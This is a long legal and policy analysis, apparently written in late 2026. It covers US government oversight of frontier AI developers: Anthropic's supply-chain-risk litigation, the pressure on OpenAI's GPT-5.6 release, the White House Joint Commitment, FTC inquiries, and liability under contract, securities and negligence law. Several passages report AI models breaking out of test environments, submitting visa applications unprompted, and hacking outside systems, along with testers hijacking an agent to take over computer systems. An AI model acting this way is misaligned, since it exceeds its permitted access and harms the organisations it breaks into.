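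By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found this hard to believe, because Hegseth had threatened days earlier to treat the company as essential to national security, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with it after the designation. Her permanent injunction still allows the government to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

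The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, criticises the ruling in a statement, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). Thayer argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. On this view, a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but not to keep that control while remaining a supplier.

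The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. That court refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

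CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains the disagreement in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The act covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt or deny its operation. Anthropic argued that this means hostile conduct. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, so the company's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress aimed the act at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that the majority's reading would cover a contractor that merely enforces contract terms the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

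For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work. The California ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the broader boycott. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

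The appeals court's ruling does not clearly allow the Pentagon to designate a developer for refusing a release review. The statute concerns what a supplier might do to systems the government uses, and a company that withholds an unreleased model is not manipulating those systems. A developer with few government customers would also lose less from being designated.

The case may still affect how developers respond to requests. Anthropic gave evidence that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin wrote that the government had tried to make a public example of the company, presumably to influence "other AI companies and defense contractors". Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued the September ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

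### When a request becomes coercion

The First Amendment allows officials to persuade a company to change what it publishes or distributes, but not to coerce it into suppressing speech. The Supreme Court drew this line in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation, reminded them it could recommend prosecutions, and told them the police had the lists. A local officer visited one distributor to check what it had done. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Court held that the distributor's compliance was not voluntary and that the scheme amounted to unconstitutional censorship.

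In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to financial regulation. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook some violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the claim proceed. A plaintiff has to show that a reasonable person could understand the conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Officials can't avoid the rule by targeting a speaker's business relationships instead of the speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on this point in Anthropic's case.

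*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be to get a court to decide such a claim. Two states and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's efforts to get platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek an injunction, because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals, or that officials were likely to cause more. The majority did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

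### Applying the test to GPT-5.6

The opinion in *Vullo* discusses four factors that lower courts use to separate persuasion from coercion. The evidence on GPT-5.6 is mixed.

| Factor | Evidence of coercion | Evidence of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Altman described officials approving each customer | OpenAI called it a request |
| Power over the company | Commerce had restricted Anthropic's models two weeks earlier | The June order gives officials no power to block a release |
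| The company's reaction | OpenAI gave up a planned open launch and objected to the process | It had already promised to cooperate, and called this the best route to a broad release |
| Reference to consequences | The order against Anthropic was recent and well known | No explicit threat is publicly known |

The risk-intelligence firm RANE describes OpenAI as acting "under pressure", but pressure alone is not enough to show coercion. A court would want to know what officials told the company in private. If someone at Commerce mentioned the letter Anthropic had received while asking OpenAI for a limited launch, the case would look much more like *Bantam Books*.

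A claim would also have to involve speech. The Rhode Island commission objected to what books contained, and Vullo allegedly objected to gun advocacy. The officials who asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 seem to have worried about hacking, and it is unsettled whether releasing a model counts as speech. Anthropic avoided this problem in California by basing its claim on its public criticism of the government. A developer that explains its refusal publicly and is then punished may therefore have a stronger case than one that refuses in private.

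A developer that complies has little reason to sue. OpenAI's announcement presents the limit as a choice, and the government would quote that in its defence. The restriction ended after 12 days, long before a court could have given a final ruling. Even a victory might gain the company little. A judge could declare that it was free to refuse the request, but the June order already implies this, and Commerce could still issue a formal export order under a separate law. A lawsuit would also antagonise the officials who would review the company's next model.

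Customers might be more willing to sue. In *Bantam Books*, four publishers brought the case after the distributor gave in. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so a company that could not get the model in June would find it easier than the *Murthy* plaintiffs did to show that the government caused its loss. But the company would still need to show that its own speech rights were at stake and, to get an injunction, that officials were likely to cut off its access again.

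## Company commitments and how they can become enforceable

While the White House kept the August framework secret, the largest developers made public promises about how they would control their own models. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. President Trump also signed it and published the two-page text on Truth Social, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The commitment is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI.

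No agency can fine a company simply for breaking this commitment, but other laws can give a company's promise legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating two of the signatories.

### The four points

The commitment asks each company to set up four layers of controls and audits. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text:

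1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
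4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The point about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and promised to carry them out whether or not the law required it.

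The text leaves most of the difficult decisions to the companies. It calls for "robust" controls but sets no standard for them and no time limit for fixing a problem. Each company picks its own auditor.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no enforcement mechanism was announced. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the agreement was "a start".

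Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the joint commitment a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Pascal's objection is strongest when a competitor is about to launch a better model, because a company then has the most to lose by keeping a voluntary promise.

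### The task force and its deadlines

Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the FTC chairman helps lead it.

The White House's AI task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. Counted from that meeting, the deadline is 12 February 2027. The task force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models and accountability for them (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

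The task force took what it called its first "action" after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It also told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force would need an agency with statutory power, such as the FTC, to punish a company that ignored this warning.

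The September text had no dates, but on 3 December task force officials met the signatories and agreed on five deadlines, which the White House published that evening. SpaceX attended for xAI, which it now owns. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
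| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, for example by checking whether it has an auditor on 1 January. But the companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The auditors may also start a month before the standards exist, which would leave them little to measure the controls against.

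Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which reported that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement but still called the agreement nonbinding. A company that misses a deadline will not have broken any rule, but it will have to explain itself to officials who also influence export controls and government contracts.

### Whether release depends on the commitment

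Under the June order, a developer lets the government examine a covered model and help choose the first outside users. Under the Joint Commitment, a company promises its customers and the public that it will supervise its own models, and its auditors report to its board.

The commitment does not make release conditional on anything. If an auditor found serious faults in a company's controls a week before a launch, the company would have to fix them to keep its promise, but it could still launch on schedule. The June order does not give officials a veto either, but they see the model before its release and can ask for a delay, as they did with GPT-5.6.

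In other ways the commitment covers more than the June order. It applies during training, so it covers models that a company uses only internally. It also includes biological and chemical threats and does not exempt open-weight models. The commitment is the broadest federal arrangement so far for the hazards that the order does not cover, although the companies decide what it requires in practice.

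### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI has tested models under separate agreements since before the June order. In August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, its parent agency, NIST, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covering major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

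The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The institute has still published some test results, in reports it and the British institute released in late 2024 on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1.

Companies sometimes publish government testers' findings themselves. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Testers combined the flaws with a known method of hijacking AI agents, and in about half of their attempts they could take over the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that government testers can find problems a developer has missed, but weaker evidence about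 what happens when a fix would take months or the company disagrees with the testers.

NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding, which parties often use when they don't intend a court to enforce the terms. NIST did not explain in its announcement how either side could withdraw. No statute requires a developer to sign or renew such an agreement, so a company that wanted to leave would at most have to follow any notice terms it had accepted.

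| | Joint Commitment | June order's review | CAISI's 2024 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Six companies | Any developer that takes part | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| What they promise | Controls, audits and board oversight | Early access to covered models; a joint choice of partners | Access to major new models before and after release |
| Who gets the findings | The company's board committee | The government | The government, with feedback to the company |
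| Does release depend on it? | No | Not under the order's text | No veto announced |

### How companies kept earlier promises

Two earlier sets of commitments help show how far companies keep such promises. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing before release and protection for unreleased model weights. Nine more companies joined over the following year. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on their publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

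These scores may understate what the companies did, because a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would have scored zero. But outsiders had no other way to check, and they can't check compliance with the Joint Commitment either unless companies publish what their auditors find.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. Unlike the Joint Commitment, the Seoul text included a condition on release. Companies would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

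By late 2025, twelve of the 20 signatories had taken the easily verified step of publishing a framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded those twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The frameworks committed the companies to much less than a safety engineer would want, but the low scores do not mean that the companies broke their promises, because the criteria were stricter than anything they had agreed to in Seoul.

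The newest pledge is a British one, the ten Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that a nonprofit drafted them after a meeting with King Charles III, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to them.

Some governments have since turned promises like these into legal duties. California penalises large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Elsewhere, anyone who wants to enforce a promise has to use a law written for another purpose.

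### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the commission has to prove that a company's claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

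The FTC has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which no federal law had required most of them to write. Its case against Facebook shows how a voluntary promise can become binding in two steps. The commission alleged in 2011 that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. Facebook settled without paying a fine and accepted an order that became final in 2012. When the commission later accused it of breaking that order, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

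A first deception case usually ends with an order, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of section 5. These orders often last 20 years, and breaking one can cost more than $50,000 per violation. An order against an AI developer could require outside audits, which would make the third point of the Joint Commitment a legal duty for that company.

If a developer told business customers in January 2027 that an independent auditor was checking its safety controls, but it had not hired one, the FTC would have a strong case. The claim would be specific and false, and it would matter to a bank deciding which model to buy. The text of the commitment would also help the FTC. It presents the four layers as a way to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, so the company would find it hard to argue that it had been speaking only to the President.

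The FTC's case would be much weaker if the company had hired an auditor but given it a narrow task. The company could argue that its controls were "robust" by its own reasonable standard, and the FTC would have to show that consumers understood the word to mean something more. Missing the board meeting would be an even weaker basis for a case, since the companies promised only to aim for it.

Only the FTC can enforce section 5. A customer or a victim of an attack can't sue under it, so if the commission decides not to act, the promise can't be enforced under that section. State consumer protection laws are often similar, but many let the state attorney general or consumers sue.

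### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

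The FTC's demands for evidence are binding in a way the Joint Commitment is not. A company can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw a demand, but if the company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a court to enforce it. A demand does not mean the commission has found that a company broke the law, and the commission may close the inquiry without bringing a case.

The inquiry began in the summer, before the companies signed the Joint Commitment, so a breach of that document can't have prompted it. Investigators could look for deception by comparing the companies' earlier statements to customers about their safeguards with what their staff knew. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack, according to Duball. Those concerns would support a deception case only if they contradicted something OpenAI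 had told customers.

The FTC could also argue that a company's practices were unfair, even if the company had made no promise. It would have to show that the practices caused or were likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits didn't outweigh it. Internal warnings would be more useful here, because they suggest that the company could have foreseen the harm. But the commission would need to identify consumers who were harmed or were likely to be, and in the known incidents the models mostly broke into other organisations' systems. It would also have to weigh any injury against the benefits of a widely used model, which are large.

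Enforcement by the FTC would be politically awkward. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting, so he knows what the companies promised, and his agency can act if they mislead customers about it. But President Trump has praised the industry for policing itself. When he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

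Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. If the FTC obtained an order requiring such changes, it would have more control over a frontier developer than the June order gives any official.

### Contract

To enforce a promise as a contract, a claimant normally has to show that the parties intended to be legally bound, that the terms were definite enough for a court to apply, and that each side gave something in exchange. The claimant must also show a breach and, to recover more than a token sum, a loss.

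The Joint Commitment would probably fail all three of the initial tests. Its most prominent signatory calls it "morally binding", which suggests it wasn't meant to create legal duties. Much of its wording is vague, and the government promised nothing in return.

Courts sometimes enforce a promise even if the promisor received nothing in return, provided someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. A hospital that chose a model because of the promised audits could try this argument. It would have to prove that it relied on the promise, and its written agreement with the developer would probably be an obstacle. Standard terms often replace any earlier statements and limit what the customer can recover.

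Anthropic's promises of June 2026 come closer to a bargain, because the Commerce Department lifted the export controls in exchange for them. But the government would gain little by suing for breach of contract. It would have difficulty proving that a late incident report caused a financial loss, and the department could send another letter instead.

The more reliable method is to write the promise into a contract from the start. A bank could require its AI supplier to provide an auditor's report every year and reserve the right to end the contract if the report is late or unfavourable. Federal agencies could do the same when they buy AI services. A supplier that lied to an agency about meeting an important condition in order to get paid could face a claim under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. Such contracts would bind only companies that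 want the business, and people outside the contract usually couldn't enforce it.

### Securities disclosure

A company that sells shares to the public also makes promises to investors, and federal law punishes it for misleading them. An investor who sues under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material, and that the investor relied on the statement in buying or selling shares and lost money because of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring its own case without proving reliance or loss.

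The SEC has applied securities law to claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 after the SEC accused them of overstating their use of AI. A false claim that an auditor had approved a developer's safety controls would be a similar misstatement.

Investors often lose these cases because the statement was too vague. Courts treat general claims about high standards or a commitment to safety as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. It is also hard to sue over silence, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a pure omission does not breach the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. A company that failed to hire an auditor and said nothing about it might therefore not be liable under that part of the rule, as long as its other statements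 did not imply that it had one.

A risk warning can also mislead investors if it presents the risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California allowed a lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, to proceed for this reason. Alphabet had told investors that security problems could harm its business when it had already discovered a flaw that exposed users' data on its social network, Google+. An AI company would have the same problem if it warned that its models might one day break into outside systems when it already knew that they had.

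Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and describes how errors, misalignment or security exploits in autonomous systems could cause harm, Duball reports. Such warnings protect the company if they are accurate and complete. The law holds a prospectus to a stricter standard than ordinary statements. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can recover losses from a company if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a material error, even an innocent one.

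Securities law compensates investors, though, not people harmed by a model. A company can also comply without making its model any safer, by admitting that it might not keep its safety promises.

### Negligence

Someone injured by an AI model could sue the developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to act as a reasonably careful company would, and that this failure caused harm of a kind the law compensates. A voluntary commitment matters mainly in deciding whether the developer was careful enough, because it is evidence of what careful companies do.

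A jury might ask why a company ignored a precaution it had publicly called critical. But courts usually treat industry custom and a company's own policies as evidence and decide for themselves what reasonable care requires. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm, partly because the boats had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt new devices. By the same reasoning, a developer could carry out all four points of the Joint Commitment and still be negligent.

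A promise can sometimes also help create the duty. In many states, a company that takes on a task to protect someone must do it carefully if carelessness would increase the danger or if people rely on the company to do it. A business that dropped its own security checks because a developer had promised to monitor the developer's models might invoke this rule. However, the rule generally covers physical harm, and a model used for hacking is most likely to cause losses of data and money. Courts often refuse to award compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases.

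A victim would also have to prove causation by showing that an audit would probably have found the flaw and that the developer would have fixed it in time. If a criminal used the model to carry out the attack, the developer would also blame the criminal, which would be a good defence unless a court found that the developer should have foreseen this kind of misuse.

The first major lawsuit over a model's own actions avoids some of these problems by relying on a statute. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack. According to Duball, they allege that OpenAI violated California's law against unauthorised access to computers, and argue that it is responsible even though the models acted autonomously. If the court agrees, the victims would not have to prove what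 a careful developer would have done, and OpenAI's safety promises would matter much less.

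## Other sources of federal authority and their constitutional limits

To block a release without export law, the government would have to rely on a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose. The most likely candidates are the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Commerce Department's rules on foreign information technology. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, consider the first two particularly promising for some kinds of oversight, but write that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. A month before the June order, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the President probably could not even make developers submit to a review.

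### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Of the act's original powers, the power to requisition property would have come closest to letting the government take control of an AI model. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Three of the original seven titles remain.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities and require companies to put government contracts first. The government could use it to claim so much of a developer's computing capacity that too little remained for a public launch. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American courts would treat limits on AI, Mark and Scher (2025) suggest that, on a generous reading, the President might also be able to make cloud companies favour customers the government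 has vetted, or refuse all others.

Title I exists to get supplies for the government, not to keep them from everyone else. The President can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is "scarce and critical" and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market. Advanced chips might qualify as scarce, but model weights probably would not, because anyone who has them can copy them and a public release does not reduce the military's supply.

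Secretary Hegseth's threat to use the act against Anthropic, over limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, was closer to the act's purpose. An analysis in Lawfare distinguishes between demanding the existing model on new contract terms and making the company retrain it, but in both cases the government would have been trying to obtain a product. Few precedents show how far the act goes, because presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

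Title III offers companies loans, purchases and subsidies. The government could pay a developer to wait, but the developer could turn the money down.

Title VII contains the information-gathering power that President Biden used in Executive Order 14110 to require reports on large models. That power also covers inspections of a company's property, so the government could argue that testing a model counts as an inspection. Ball and Frazier doubt this, because they see the power as a way to find weak points in supply chains and say that making a company hand over a model does not fit neatly anywhere in the act. Even if a court allowed the testing, officials would only learn what the model could do. They would need another law to keep it off the market.

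Title VII also allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence with some protection from antitrust law. Rival developers might be able to use this to agree to delay releases together, which would otherwise look like collusion, but the agreement would bind only those that joined.

Most of the act's powers are also temporary. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The power to approve voluntary agreements does not expire. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported new funding for a gas pipeline on 22 October, which suggests that at least the financial powers continued, though after a law lapses the government can sometimes still spend money it had already committed.

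A bill to renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 would make Title I harder to use against a developer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would let the President use Title I's priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April.

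### Emergency economic powers

IEEPA, enacted in 1977, is better suited to a ban. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad, and may then "prevent or prohibit" transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. Wilfully breaking such an order is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

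The government could most plausibly use the act to stop a developer from serving customers in particular countries. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. The government would therefore not have to argue that answering a prompt is an export. If the government banned all foreign users, a developer that couldn't check nationality would have to withdraw its model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

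A release limited to Americans is harder to regulate because a transaction between an American company and American customers involves no obvious foreign interest. Officials could point to the company's foreign shareholders, but a court would be reluctant to accept that theory because it would let the President regulate nearly every large company in the country.

Congress has also barred the President from using the act to restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" in any format, such as publications, films and photographs. In 2020, two federal judges relied on this exception to block the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. They found that the restrictions probably interfered with the exchange of such materials, even though the government said it was regulating a business.

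According to the Harvard Law Review, an AI model and its answers are arguably informational materials too. The government could reply that the Treasury's sanctions rules protect only materials that already exist, while a model writes its answer after the user asks. Weights exist before a release, but they look much less like a publication. The exception for informational materials also excludes some exports that other laws control on national security grounds, so the government might still have to show that export law covers the model.

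### Rules on foreign information technology

Trump's Executive Order 13873, signed in May 2019, used IEEPA to declare an emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information and communications technology. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct. The department used this power in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States.

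The order could support a similar ban on a Chinese AI model. Commerce could, for example, stop American cloud companies from offering it. Such a ban would face the same objection about informational materials, and it would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The order would be much harder to use against an American developer. The Harvard Law Review notes that it targets imports and requires officials to identify foreign adversaries. A rule against technology from China does not obviously apply to an American model exported to France, let alone one released within the United States.

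### How a court would read these statutes

For forty years, if a statute was ambiguous, judges accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency can still try to persuade them.

Courts are more likely to be persuaded by an agency's reading of a statute if its reasoning is thorough and its position consistent. A claim that the Defense Production Act authorises AI licensing would be less persuasive because no administration since 1950 has read it that way. The government would have a better argument where Congress expressly gave the President discretion. Title I, for example, lets the President act when he "deems" it necessary for national defence, and *Loper Bright* requires courts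 to respect such grants of discretion. But this discretion covers when to allocate supplies and does not allow the President to forbid a product.

The major questions doctrine is a larger obstacle. It requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before making a decision of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had used its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants to justify a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. The Supreme Court ruled that this phrase was too vague to support a restructuring of the country's energy market. A year later, it rejected the Biden administration's plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules.

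Mark and Scher have no doubt that the major questions doctrine would apply to an approval system for AI models, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. Courts are also suspicious when the government suddenly finds a new power in an old statute, as it would appear to do if it based the system on a decades-old law about war production or sanctions.

### The tariff ruling

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not allow the President to impose tariffs. The government had relied on the power to "regulate" imports, but the majority reasoned that regulating does not ordinarily include taxing, and that Congress mentions tariffs expressly when it wants to delegate the power to impose them.

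This does not directly prevent the use of IEEPA against an AI model, because a ban on release is not a tax. The act never mentions tariffs, but it does mention prohibiting exports. The opinion also describes the act's powers as ways to sanction foreigners or control "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". That description supports limits on foreign customers much more than it supports requiring a licence for domestic sales.

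The justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues applied the doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergencies. Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the two other dissenters thought IEEPA clearly allowed tariffs. They also thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs statutes.

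Kavanaugh's view would help a government that presented its AI rule as a response to foreign threats. Roberts rejected that view for tariffs, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, but left room for a different answer on other powers that affect foreign relations. The argument would be weaker for a licence that covered domestic customers. All three dissenters had joined the majority in *West Virginia*. Kagan and the justices who joined her would still look for a mention of something like a licence in the statute.

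### Would courts stop a licensing rule at once?

If the President, without a new statute, required a Commerce Department licence for every American model above the NSA's cyber threshold, a developer could sue. It could ask for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the rule during the case. To get one, it would have to show, among other things, that it was likely to win and that without the injunction it would suffer harm that money could not repair.

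Just Security expects courts to block such a scheme at once and doubts that even a Supreme Court majority sympathetic to Trump would rush to approve it. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) likewise says that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to license advanced models. If the rule cited no statute, the steel seizure case would be a close precedent for striking it down.

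But Just Security's prediction concerns a scheme without "even an arguable statutory basis", and government lawyers would almost certainly cite a statute. Rozenshtein, for example, thinks using export law against Anthropic is at least plausible on its face, although he criticises the letter for lacking standards and thinks Congress should create a proper system. The government could also restrict one model at a time instead of making a general rule. An order to a single company looks less like a decision of great national importance, even if several such orders have the same effect as a licensing system.

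Even a successful challenge can take a long time. Two lower courts ruled against the IEEPA tariffs in 2025 but put their decisions on hold during the appeal, so the tariffs remained in force for about a year. The steel case reached a final ruling in under two months, but an appeals court suspended the first order against the government in that case too. Courts would probably strike down a general licensing rule for domestic releases, but if they left it in place for a year first, it could delay several generations of models.

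### Code, weights and outputs as speech

Congress could grant the missing authority in a new statute, but the statute must comply with the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued when the State Department required a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. A federal district court in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals court panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The panel stressed that its ruling did not cover all software, and it did not decide the status of object code, the version a computer runs. The full appeals court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its controls, so *Bernstein*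 binds no other court.

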